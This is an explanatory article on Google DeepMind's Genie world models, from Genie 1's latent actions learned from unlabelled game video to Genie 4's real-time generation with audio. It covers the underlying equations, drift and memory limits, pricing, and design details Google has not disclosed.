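# Genie 4: Google DeepMind's real-time world model with native audio

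## What a world model is, and what Google released

Genie 4 is an AI model from Google DeepMind that generates a scene while a person moves through it. The user describes a place in words or supplies a picture, moves around it with the keyboard, and types changes (snow, a new animal, a different camera angle) as the scene runs. The model generates sound as well as images. Google announced it on 27 October 2026 as the successor to Genie 3, from August 2025. Both are *world models*.

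### Predicting the next observation

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who co-lead the Genie project, compares this to how a language model works. A language model learns a representation of language by learning to predict the next word of a text, while a world model learns to predict what happens next in a scene, given the actions of an agent (a person at a keyboard, or a program). Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term, and calls it the first work to train such a model on visual input.

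As a conditional probability, the prediction looks like this:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t},\; a_{1:t},\; c_{1:t})$$

The bar means "given": the expression is the probability of what stands to its left, once everything to its right has happened. The symbols are:

- $t$ counts steps. One step is one frame of video.
- $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, meaning what reaches the user at that moment. Fruchter restricts the word to what the user sees; for Genie 4 it has to cover what the user hears too.
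- $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, such as holding down the key for "forward", or pressing nothing.
- $c_t$ is the text in force at step $t$: the opening description plus whatever the user has typed since.
- $o_{1:t}$ is shorthand for the whole run of observations from the first to the latest, and likewise for $a_{1:t}$ and $c_{1:t}$.

雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the next stretch of the scene as depending on the visual history, the control actions and the text currently in effect. The equation here is a standard way to write that dependence. Google has not published an equation for Genie 4.

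The prediction has to be a probability distribution because the past rarely determines what comes next. If a user starts from a photograph of a street and turns the first corner, thousands of different side streets would fit the photograph. The model assigns probabilities to the candidates and samples one. That side street then becomes part of $o_{1:t}$, so the same shopfronts should be there if the user walks away and returns. The prediction must also depend on the action $a_t$, since "turn left" and "turn right" must lead to different predictions from the same history. A model that ignored $a_t$ would only continue the video, whatever the user did.

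### How this differs from a video generator and from a game engine

A video generator models a simpler distribution, $p(o_{1:T} \mid c)$, which covers complete clips of $T$ frames given one description $c$. Google also sells a video generator, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds and accepts edits in conversation, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). The edits happen between clips. During playback there is no action $a_t$, so a viewer can pause or rewind but can't change the scene. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) described the previous Genie model's advance as the move from passive video to simulation that a user controls in real time.

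Video games have given users control for decades, using a game engine. This is a program that stores a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a shape, and applies written rules to them. At each step it updates the numbers, such as a ball's position and speed after it hits a wall, and then draws the picture. But in the interview Fruchter says that Genie simulates the whole scene with no game engine running behind it. If the user bumps into a ball and it rolls, that is because frames of a rolling ball are likely to follow frames in which somebody bumps into one.

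An engine needs people to build every object and write every rule, whereas Genie 4 needs a paragraph of text. But when a ball goes behind a wall in an engine, the program still holds its coordinates. In a generated world, the ball lasts only as long as the model carries it forward from earlier frames. A generated world also has no record of forces to inspect. As 雷峰网 points out, a smooth, convincing video of a robot hand grasping an object does not establish that the contact and friction would have held. The text term makes this worse, because if the instruction in $c_t$ names a successful grasp, the model may show one even if the preceding movements would not have produced it. The early experiments with agents in Genie 3 had no such term. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reported that the simulation had no information about the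 agent's goals and responded only to its actions.

### Frame by frame, against the clock

Genie 3 generates its worlds *autoregressively*, which means that it produces each new frame from the frames and actions before it. TechTalks notes that large language models use the same mechanism to write text. The loop is short:

1. Read the key the user is pressing and any text in force.
2. Compute the probabilities for the next frame, given the history so far.
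3. Draw one frame from those probabilities and show it.
4. Add that frame to the history and start again.

A whole session is then a chain of such predictions, and for a given series of key presses and text its probability is their product:

$$p(o_{2:T} \mid o_1,\; a_{1:T-1},\; c_{1:T-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t},\; a_{1:t},\; c_{1:t})$$

Here $o_1$ is the opening frame and $T$ is the number of frames in the session. Each factor on the right contains only actions up to step $t$, because the user has not pressed the later keys yet. A video generator can adjust the start of a clip to suit its ending before anyone sees the clip, but a world model can't change earlier frames because the user has already watched them.

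The history that the model reads in step 2 consists mostly of its own output, so a small mistake (a window that moves slightly, a coat that changes shade) becomes part of the input for the next frame, and errors can build on one another. This gradual build-up is usually called *drift*. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists drift among the model's limitations and says that it grows more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex text edits, and when the user moves around the scene.

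A world model's consistency also depends on how much history it uses. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft by Decart and Etched, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, describes how a player who looked straight up at the sky, or down at the ground, found a brand new world on looking back. A frame full of sky contains no information about the landscape below it. Conditioning on more of the past remedies this but requires more computation. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) quotes Google on why this was difficult in Genie 3. The model must take into account a trajectory that grows with time. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to information from a minute ago, and it must do all this several times a second as new inputs arrive.

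According to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Google's blog and the technology press, Genie 4 limits this burden by generating frame by frame over a rolling window, with no lasting three-dimensional assets. In the notation above, a rolling window would replace $o_{1:t}$ with $o_{t-k+1:t}$, the latest $k$ frames. Anything that leaves the window is lost unless another part of the system records it. The same report says that users cannot reopen a session after it ends, which is consistent with this design because the system has no list of objects to save to disk, as a game engine does.

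A real-time world model must also generate frames as fast as they are shown. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second at a resolution of 720p, which in widescreen is 1,280 by 720 pixels. For each frame, the system has about 42 milliseconds on average to take in the user's input, consult the history and produce some 920,000 pixels, and it must do this 1,440 times a minute. A video generator has no such deadline. If a 15-second clip takes two minutes to make, the customer waits, and the clip still plays smoothly.

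The 42 milliseconds are a limit on throughput, and the delay a user feels is much longer. According to 凤凰网科技, which cites a guide Google wrote for developers, Genie 4 responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast network, and to typed text in 1 to 2 seconds. At 24 frames a second, about 5 to 12 frames pass before a key press shows, and 24 to 48 before typed text does. The network causes some of this delay. Control becomes visibly sluggish when the round trip to Google's servers exceeds 150 milliseconds, and those servers are all in the United States for now.

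### The October release

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's blog, presents the model as real-time world simulation with native audio, better physics, natural human motion and steering by Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Google released it as a research preview, open only to testers it had picked. 智东西's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), the most detailed press account of the launch, says these testers came from film and other creative work, journalism, education, games and engineering. Film-makers used the model to rehearse shots, changing the light or dialogue from take to take. News photographers tried turning archive photographs into scenes that viewers could enter.

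Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Google AI Ultra subscribers and a group of early-access developers would get access next. Google opened the model to eligible subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers a day later.

Genie 4 starts from a text description, an image, or both. An image can serve as the first frame, the $o_1$ of the formula, and the text then describes how things in it should behave. In the example prompts on Google DeepMind's page, the opening text specifies much of the scene. Several prompts have two labelled parts, one for the environment and one for the "character", which can be an object such as a watermelon on a stone plinth or a river of pink satin winding through a meadow. Some run to hundreds of words and consist largely of prohibitions. A prompt for a stained-glass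 landscape, for example, rules out real grass, real water, a normal sky and any text. Google acknowledges that legible lettering often appears only when the opening description includes it. Later prompts can be short. The user steers by keyboard and types requests for new weather, a new character, another camera position or a particular sound, and the model applies them to the scene already running. All output carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that helps identify material as AI-generated.

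### The parts Google has named

Genie 4 itself renders the scene. According to Google DeepMind, it "incorporates and builds on capabilities from the Gemini family". Gemini Omni, the family that includes the 15-second video generator, keeps the simulation close to how the real world looks and behaves. Other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep events coherent. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acts as a guiding agent that watches the scene and plans its next steps.

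"Anchors" is vague about how Omni and Genie 4 are connected. It could mean that Google built Genie 4 from a trained Omni model, so that Genie 4 kept Omni's knowledge of how water and faces look. It could also mean that Omni produced or labelled video used to train Genie 4, or that Omni runs alongside Genie 4 during a session and corrects it. The frame budget is some evidence against the last possibility, because a second large video model would have to fit into the same 42 milliseconds or lag behind the picture. There is little evidence for choosing between the other two.

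The role of the reasoning models is clearer because it is visible in the product. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, told reporters to expect more "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie takes both as input and simulates them in real time. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) includes the remark, taken from TechCrunch's report of the briefing. In the formula, $c_t$ then comes from Gemini as well as the user.

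### What Google has not disclosed

In October the list of unknowns included basic specifications. The release for developers shortened it. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) confirms a resolution of 720p, and 凤凰网科技 adds 24 frames a second, stereo sound and a fixed widescreen format. On paper, then, Genie 4 draws at the same size and speed as Genie 3, and any gain in realism has to come from what is in the frames. Google does not appear to have published a model card, the summary of a model's design, data and tests that often accompanies a release, and these matters remain open:

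- **Architecture.** 雷峰网 observes that DeepMind has not described the full network, or how text that arrives in mid-scene enters it. The analysis sketches two possibilities. The model might hold everything about the objects implicitly, in the visual features that it carries from frame to frame, which copes well with rich scenery but puts no firm constraint on which object is where. Or it might also keep a structured record of objects, positions and completed events, which is better for tasks but hard to keep in step with the picture. The reported rolling window without 3D assets points towards the first, though it does not exclude a written record on Gemini's side.
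- **Size.** The product page gives no parameter count.
- **Training data.** The page does not state which video Google used, how much of it, or how the model learned to connect a key with a movement.
- **Length of the window.** The value of $k$ would say a lot about how long a place can survive out of sight.
- **Running cost.** Google has published a price, which is a different thing.

That price works out to about $6.05 per minute of generated world, based on 凤凰网科技's figures. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 a second at the same resolution, or $4.20 a minute, so Google charges roughly 44% more for a minute that responds to the user than for one that does not. Neither price shows what the computation costs, since companies set prices for many reasons.

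The price gives a small hint about how the model works. Google bills video output by the token, the unit in which AI models process data, at $17.50 per million. At $6.05 a minute, that comes to about 346,000 tokens a minute, or 240 for each of the 1,440 frames. These tokens may be only an accounting convention. If they do match something inside the model, each one represents more than 3,800 pixels, and such heavy compression would help explain how the model finishes a frame in 42 milliseconds.

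## Genie 1: learning controls from unlabelled video

To learn what an action does, a world model needs examples of actions paired with their results, but most video records only the results. A clip of somebody playing a game shows the character jump but not the key the player pressed. In the notation of the previous section, the internet has a vast amount of $o_{1:t}$ and almost no $a_{1:t}$. Researchers can record both, but this is expensive, and each dataset tends to cover a single game or type of robot.

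In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Jack Parker-Holder describes learning controls from unlabelled video as the big challenge behind the first Genie model. In 2022 the team was training software agents in simulated environments that weren't varied enough, so it decided to train a model to generate environments. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) got around the missing labels with a model that infers a small set of controls, called *latent actions*, from video alone. Each latent action stands for a kind of change between one frame and the next, and a player can later use it like a button. The work won a best paper award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

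### The training videos

The team chose two-dimensional platform games, in which a character seen from the side runs and jumps between ledges. It collected public internet videos whose titles named the genre and included a word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough", and excluded those with words such as "unboxing" in the title. This produced 55 million clips of 16 seconds each, or about 244,000 hours.

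Many of the clips were poor, with menu screens or streamers' faces in the way. Team members spent about ten hours in total rating 10,000 videos from 1 to 5. They then trained a small classifier on the best and worst videos and used it to discard almost nine tenths of the collection. This left 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours, at 160 by 90 pixels and 10 frames per second. A test model with 580 million parameters scored 54.8 on Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) when trained on the smaller set, compared with 61.4 on the full set. FVD measures how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

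### The video tokenizer

Genie 1 has three parts. The first, the video tokenizer, compresses each frame into a grid of whole numbers. It has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder:

1. The encoder turns each patch of 4 by 4 pixels into a list of 32 numbers.
2. The tokenizer replaces that list with the closest of the 1,024 entries in its codebook. The entry's index is the token.
3. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the tokens.

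Training adjusts all three so that the rebuilt picture resembles the original. Bruce and colleagues give training totals that work out to 920 tokens per frame, which fits a 40 by 23 grid.

A clip of 16 frames therefore has 14,720 tokens. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every other, which would take more than 200 million comparisons in each layer. Genie 1 alternates between layers that compare the tokens within a single frame and layers that compare tokens at the same position in different frames. One layer of each kind together needs about 14 million comparisons, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the clip rather than to its square. All three parts of Genie 1 use this design. It also improved the tokenizer's pictures, giving an FVD of 81.4, against 114.5 for a version that compressed each frame separately and 272.7 for one that compared every token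 with every other and tended to overfit.

### The latent action model

The second part infers the controls. During training, an encoder $E$ receives the frames so far *and* the next frame, so it has access to the answer. It outputs a list of numbers, which the model replaces with the closest of only eight codebook entries, $e_0$ to $e_7$. A decoder $D$ then has to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen codes:

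$$\tilde{a}_t = \arg\min_{e_k} \lVert E(o_{1:t},\, o_{t+1}) - e_k \rVert, \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = D(o_{1:t},\; \tilde{a}_{1:t})$$

Here $\tilde{a}_t$ is the latent action and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted frame. Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

Without the small codebook, the encoder could pass the decoder a compressed copy of the next frame, and the "action" would be useless to a player. Eight codes make this impossible because a choice among eight carries only three bits, whereas a frame's 920 tokens, with 1,024 possible values each, carry up to 9,200 bits in total. The three bits reduce the error most if they carry information that matters for the next frame and that the decoder can't work out from earlier frames. If a character is already falling, the earlier frames show it, so a code for "keeps falling" would add little. Whether the player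 is about to jump or turn left is much harder to predict, and it changes a lot of pixels, especially when the whole scene scrolls with the character.

Suppose one training clip shows a knight standing on a ledge, and in the next frame the knight is six pixels higher. The encoder's output has 32 numbers, but this example uses only two, (0.1, 0.9). If code 2 is at (0, 1) and code 5 is at (1, 0), the output is 0.14 from code 2 and 1.27 from code 5, so the decoder receives code 2 along with the earlier frames. From these it has to draw the knight in the air. If the encoder also used code 2 for running left in other clips, the decoder would often draw the wrong movement or a blur of both, and training would push the encoder to use a different code for each movement.

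If a user supplies a new image, such as a child's drawing of a bear on a hill, and enters "2", the next frame should show the bear leaving the ground. Code 2 is only three bits, too small to hold a picture of a knight, so the bear's appearance has to come from the drawing. The height of the jump has to come from the jumps in the training videos.

A small codebook doesn't guarantee this result, because the training objective doesn't define actions such as jumping, and a code could in principle mean one thing in a forest and another in a cave. Bruce and colleagues checked by applying the same code five times in a row from four different starting frames. The codes had consistent effects across the frames, and the ones shown in the paper correspond to left, right, jump and doing nothing. The codes have no names, so a new player has to try each one, which the team compares to learning the buttons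 of an unfamiliar controller. This is also a reason to keep the number of codes low, since a larger codebook improved the model but made it harder to play.

### The dynamics model

The third part generates the world by predicting the tokens of the next frame from the latent actions and the tokens of earlier frames. During training, the team randomly hid at least half of the input tokens. When generating, the model fills in each frame's tokens over 25 rounds.

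The latent action model and the dynamics model train at the same time, but only errors from the latent action model's own decoder change the action codes. After training, Genie keeps only the eight codebook entries from the latent action model, and the player, rather than the encoder, picks one for each step. The dynamics model then predicts the next frame's tokens, the tokenizer's decoder turns them into an image, and the player picks again.

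The dynamics model has 10.1 billion parameters, the tokenizer 200 million and the latent action model 300 million. The paper gives the total as 10.7 billion. The team trained the final dynamics model on 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips. They tested Genie 1 on starting images unlike its training data, including computer-generated pictures, hand-drawn sketches and photographs. Characters moved in response to the codes in all three. In one generated landscape, the foreground moved faster than the background, as it does in many platform games.

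### How much control the codes give

A model could produce attractive video and still ignore the player, so the team needed a separate measure of control. It took a real clip and generated it twice, once with the latent actions inferred from that clip and once with random ones. It then compared both versions with the real frame:

$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(o_t, \hat{o}_t) - \text{PSNR}(o_t, \hat{o}'_t)$$

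PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures in decibels how closely two pictures match. The frame $\hat{o}_t$ is generated from the inferred codes and $\hat{o}'_t$ from random ones, and the team reports the difference in PSNR at the fourth frame. If the codes had no effect, the difference would be around zero. A 2.5-billion-parameter version scored 1.91 decibels on platform games, so random codes gave roughly 55% more squared error than the inferred ones.

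The measure doesn't show whether the codes are meaningful controls. A code that turned the sky red would also score well if skies in the training videos sometimes turned red. The evidence that the codes are meaningful controls comes from the repeated-code test and the imitation experiment below.

The team used the measure to choose the latent action model's input. When the model was given the tokenizer's output instead of raw pixels, the control score on platform games fell from 1.91 to 1.33, even though the FVD was slightly better. Bruce and colleagues suggest that tokenization lost some information about movement.

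### Robot video

To test whether the method worked beyond games, the team trained a separate model with 2.5 billion parameters on robot recordings. The data combined about 130,000 demonstrations, 209,000 episodes from earlier work with real robots, and some simulated footage. Some of these datasets include the commands sent to the robots, but the team used only the video.

The model reached an FVD of 82.7. Its codes again had consistent effects, with the same codes moving the arm down, up and left from three different starting frames. The model also learned how some soft objects deform, such as a bag of crisps in the gripper. In the interview, Parker-Holder speaks of discovering a "general, universal action space", but the games and the robots each had their own model and their own codes. The results support a shared set of controls within each domain, but don't show whether one set could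 cover both.

### Imitating an expert in CoinRun

The most demanding test of the codes used CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The aim was to learn a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) by watching an expert whose key presses were mostly unavailable. The expert was itself a trained agent. The procedure had four steps:

1. The team ran the latent action model, already trained on internet videos and now fixed, over recordings of the expert. This labelled each pair of frames with one of the eight codes.
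2. It trained a policy to predict the expert's code from the current and recent frames.
3. It took a small set of expert recordings with real key presses and listed, for each code, the key presses that had accompanied it.
4. During play, the policy chose a code, and the system picked a real key press from that code's list.

The team compared the policy built on latent actions with an "oracle" that learned from the expert's real key presses throughout, and used an agent acting at random as the lower bound. They measured the share of 100 levels that each agent solved, averaged over five training runs, in an easy and a hard version of the game. The policy matched the oracle with as few as 200 labelled expert samples.

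This is good evidence that the codes have stable meanings, because the lists in step 3 don't depend on what is on the screen. If code 2 had meant "jump" on some levels and "left" on others, its list would have mixed the two actions and the policy would have failed. But CoinRun belongs to the genre on which the model trained, even if the training videos almost certainly didn't include the game itself. The experiment also used the latent action model only as a labelling tool, and the policy played in the real CoinRun, not a generated world. Training agents inside generated scenes came with later Genie models.

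### What Genie 1 could not do

Genie 1 generated about one frame per second, a tenth of the speed of its training videos. Each frame required 25 rounds of prediction from a network with 10 billion parameters, which probably explains much of the delay. Its memory covered 16 frames ($k = 16$ in the notation of the previous section), or only 1.6 seconds of play. The model sometimes produced implausible events. To start a world from text, a separate program first had to turn the description into an image. The player could take only eight actions.

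Google did not release the trained model or its data, but it published instructions for reproducing a small version in under a week on a single processor. This version is trained on CoinRun with six codes.

### Latent actions in newer models

Action labels are still scarce, which the survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists as a major bottleneck. It proposes combining latent actions with stronger assumptions about geometry and how bodies move. Researchers have also applied latent actions to robotics. *RepWAM* (2026) traces the use of latent actions from Genie through LAPO, which used them to learn policies, to LAPA, which used them to pre-train models that control robot arms.

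Eight codes suit a platform game, but ordinary video contains people dancing, cars driving into view and fingers forming guitar chords. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models at Meta on a large collection of YouTube videos and compared discrete codes with continuous latent actions of 128 numbers. To stop the continuous actions from copying the next frame, they either added noise or penalized the use of many numbers at once. When a man walked into a scene, the models with continuous actions reproduced him fairly well, while the model with discrete codes produced something closer to a blob.

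Continuous actions might have succeeded by encoding the next frame, so Garrido and colleagues tested for this by splicing unrelated videos together. A model that copied the next frame would handle the cut easily, but the prediction error at least doubled in every version. The actions also transferred between very different objects. When the team applied the latent actions from a video of a man moving left to a flying ball, the ball stopped and then moved left.

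Discrete codes kept one advantage, which was that their error rose less when actions were transferred between videos. The team inferred actions from one video, applied them to a second, inferred them again from the result and applied them back to the first. On videos of human activity, this raised the error by 3 to 7% for discrete codes and by 13 to 34% for continuous ones, although the most expressive continuous versions still had the lowest error afterwards. Discrete codes also did well on simple robot and navigation tasks, so Genie 1's choice of discrete codes was reasonable for its material.

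The Meta experiments also show why the CoinRun lists would be hard to use elsewhere. Natural videos have no common body or controller, and the latent actions described movement at a particular place in the camera's view. In a scene with two people, an action taken from a walking man moved only the person nearest to his position. When the team trained a small network to translate robot commands into latent actions using the commands alone, it learned to output an action that produced no movement. Once the network also received information about the preceding frames, the model could plan movements of a real type of robot arm about as well as a comparable model trained with known actions.

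Several other groups are trying to make each action mean the same thing in every context. *Olaf-World* (2026) argues that learning from isolated clips doesn't ensure this, and ties latent actions to their effects over a whole sequence. *CLAW* (2026) trains continuous latent actions and the world model together from start to finish. *OneLA* (2026) comes closest to the universal action space that Parker-Holder described. It builds actions from a shared dictionary of basic motions and trains on labelled and unlabelled video, so that driving, robotics, games and navigation can share one interface.

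Google does not appear to have said whether its later Genie models learn actions in this way. Parker-Holder's account of the path to Genie 3 mentions latent actions only for Genie 1. Google DeepMind's announcement of Genie 2 calls it a "latent diffusion model", but "latent" there refers to compressed frames. Genie 2's actions are keyboard and mouse inputs, and the announcement does not explain how the model learned them.

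Genie 2 was probably trained with some labelled data, because its W key means "forward" from the start, whereas nobody knew what Genie 1's codes did until they tried them. Google could have recorded key presses along with part of the video. It could also have trained a labelling model on a small recorded sample and used it to label the rest, as Video PreTraining (VPT) did earlier. Or it could have kept latent actions and learned a translation from keys to codes, as Meta did for robot commands. Mouse movements vary continuously, so this last approach would probably have needed far more than eight codes.

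## Genie 2 and Genie 3: three-dimensional worlds in real time

Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 on 4 December 2024. Genie 1 had turned pictures into side-on platform games with eight unnamed controls. Genie 2 takes ordinary keyboard and mouse input and generates scenes viewed through a character's eyes, from behind the character or from above at an angle. In the announcement, *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) call these worlds 3D, though the model still outputs a series of flat pictures that depict three-dimensional scenes.

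Each world starts from one image. For most of the published examples, Google's text-to-image model Imagen 3 generated that image from a text description, but the team also used photographs and an artist's concept drawings. The model must infer from the image what the keys control. If the image shows a robot in a forest, the arrow keys should move the robot, not the trees or clouds. The team also started worlds from pictures of a paper plane, a dragon, a hawk and a parachute to test how well the model animated them.

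### Diffusion, one frame at a time

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues describe Genie 2 as an autoregressive latent diffusion model. As in Genie 1, the system compresses each frame to a small grid of numbers, predicts the next grid and turns it back into a picture. Genie 1 built each frame by choosing tokens from a fixed codebook, whereas Genie 2, as a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

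Google has not published Genie 2's equations, but the textbook version is short. In training, the system takes the latent form $z_{t+1}$ of a real next frame and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z^{s}_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-s}\; z_{t+1} + \sqrt{s}\; \epsilon$$

The noise level $s$ runs from 0 (the clean frame) to 1 (pure noise). The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives this noisy grid, the noise level, the earlier latent frames and the actions, and has to estimate the noise. Training reduces the squared error:

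$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{s}_{t+1},\; s,\; z_{1:t},\; a_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

To generate a frame, the model starts with a grid of pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats until the grid is clean. Different starting noise leads to different frames, so the model can produce one particular side street when thousands would fit. A network trained with squared error to predict the whole frame in a single step would tend to produce a blurry average of all those streets.

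The transformer uses a causal mask, as large language models do, so it can't use later frames when it predicts an earlier one. Without the mask, the model could learn during training to copy from frames that won't exist yet when somebody plays.

Genie 2 also needs the player's key to have a visible effect, and this doesn't follow automatically from good prediction. In most video the recent frames already give away most of the next one, so a model can get a low error while it pays little attention to the action. DeepMind's remedy is *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that exaggerates the difference an input makes. In its usual form, training leaves out the action at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During play the model makes both predictions and combines them:

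$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(a_t) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for "no action given" and $w$ is the guidance strength. With $w = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction, and a larger $w$ makes the result follow the key more strongly.

Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in the prediction measures how far the robot moves to the right. The robot was already drifting right, so the model predicts 0.2 without the key as input. With "right" pressed it predicts 0.5, and with "left" pressed it predicts −0.1. If $w = 3$, "right" becomes 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1 and "left" becomes 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7. The gap between the two keys grows from 0.6 to 1.8. Setting $w$ too high tends to produce exaggerated or unnatural frames. Making the second prediction, without the key, also roughly doubles the computation.

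### The full model and the fast one

Google made the videos in its Genie 2 announcement with the undistilled base model. A distilled version runs in real time at lower quality. Distillation trains a faster model to reproduce the results of a slower one. The faster model may be smaller or remove the noise in fewer steps. Google did not specify which approach it used for Genie 2.

In a hypothetical case where the full model took 50 steps per frame and made two predictions at each step for guidance, generating 24 frames per second would require 2,400 passes through the network every second. A distilled model that needed four steps, with the effect of guidance trained into it, would require 96.

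So nobody outside Google saw one system combine the quality of the published clips with real-time play. Outsiders also could not try either version, as Willison noted at the time.

### How long Genie 2's worlds lasted

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues report that Genie 2 can keep a world consistent for up to a minute, and that most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. The shorter range probably describes ordinary use better. Parker-Holder later told a16z speedrun that the worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds, and that their picture quality did not match that of the video generators of the day.

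Within that time, Genie 2 could sometimes correctly redraw parts of the scene that had left the view. This improved on Oasis, which lost the landscape whenever the player looked at the sky. Google tested this ability partly by having a software agent turn around and walk behind a house.

The announcement ends by showing a few of the model's failures. In one clip a ghost appears in a garden while the player presses nothing, and in another the character does parkour instead of snowboarding. The ghost is probably an unlucky sample from the model's probability distribution, while the parkour is a failure of control that guidance didn't prevent.

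### Genie 3's specifications

After Genie 2, Parker-Holder's team developed Genie 3 with Shlomi Fruchter, who had co-led the video generator Veo 2 and worked on GameNGen, which simulates the game *Doom* in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025 as DeepMind's first world model to allow interaction in real time. A distilled, lower-quality version of Genie 2 had already allowed this, but Genie 3 did not need a separate version for play, and the recordings in its announcement are of live sessions.

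At launch, users entered a text description and explored the resulting world at 720p and 24 frames per second. *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's later page for the consumer version, lists 20 to 24 frames per second for subscribers.

Google disclosed less about Genie 3's design than about Genie 2's. The Genie 3 announcement confirms that the model generates frame by frame but does not mention diffusion, guidance or distillation. Genie 3 probably still used diffusion, as Genie 2 did. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, the Genie 4 team describes its system as a collaboration between language models and a diffusion model. It would be a little surprising if Google had dropped diffusion for Genie 3 and then brought it back.

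Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's worlds stay "largely consistent" for several minutes, while its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. Both can be true because a tower that stays in view for three minutes can be copied from one frame to the next, so the model needs only the most recent frames. If the user turns away for 90 seconds, the frames that showed the tower are too old for the model to use. The model would then have to redraw the tower from whatever clues remained, and might draw a different one.

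One minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames, compared with 16 for Genie 1. If Genie 3 used 920 tokens per frame, as Genie 1 did for its much smaller frames, a minute of history would be more than 1.3 million tokens. The model presumably compresses the past heavily or uses only part of it.

The published evidence for Genie 3's memory is a set of stills from a generated Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. Trees to the left of the building leave the view and come back unchanged. This is a good result, but it covers only 40 seconds of an example that Google chose. Google gave a more modest account at the 2026 Game Developers Conference. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* relays a report from the newsletter Gamefile that Genie 3's worlds begin to lose consistency after about a minute because of memory limits.

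### Consistency without a stored scene

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency an *emergent* capability, meaning it arose from training without anyone building it in. They contrast this with neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and Gaussian splatting, which rely on an explicit 3D representation. Both methods reconstruct a place, usually from photographs, and then draw it from new viewpoints.

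A NeRF stores the place in a small neural network. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density. Gaussian splatting stores a long list of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, both methods blend whatever lies along the line of sight, from front to back:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\, \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

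$C$ is the colour of the pixel, and $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th item along the line. The product is the share of the $i$-th item's light that gets past everything in front of it. If a red curtain with opacity 0.5 hangs in front of a solid white wall, the pixel is pink, an equal mix of red and white.

The procedure amounts to a function $o_t = R(S, v_t)$, where $S$ is the stored scene, $v_t$ is the camera's position and direction, and $R$ is the drawing rule. The picture depends on time only through the camera, so a user who returns to the same spot and faces the same way sees the same picture, however much time has passed.

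Genie 3 has no $S$ of this kind and, as far as Google has described it, no $v_t$ either. The model receives key presses rather than coordinates. Suppose a user looks at a fountain, turns right through a full circle and faces the fountain again. A program with a stored scene adds up the angles and draws the fountain. Genie 3 has to produce a frame that matches one from, say, 15 seconds earlier, using only the past frames and the key presses.

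The model can probably do this because training rewarded it. Cameras in real video often pan away from something and back, and a model that reproduces the earlier view makes a smaller error than one that invents a new view. If so, the ability should fail after long absences, for small details and on complicated routes, since no rule in the system forces two views of the fountain to agree.

DeepMind argues that the approach produces more varied worlds, because those created frame by frame from a description and the user's actions are "far more dynamic and rich". It gives no measurements for this comparison, but the basic point is sound. A NeRF made from photographs of a harbour contains the waves as they were photographed. Researchers have extended both methods to moving scenes, but these extensions mostly replay recorded motion, and they do not work out how the water would respond to a boat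 that was not in the recording.

This approach does not guarantee that the scene will stay consistent. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) treats the same design as evidence of a fundamental challenge for purely generative world models. Stephen Totilo of Gamefile, cited by WN Hub, finds Genie 3's scenes closer to interactive video than to a standard 3D game world.

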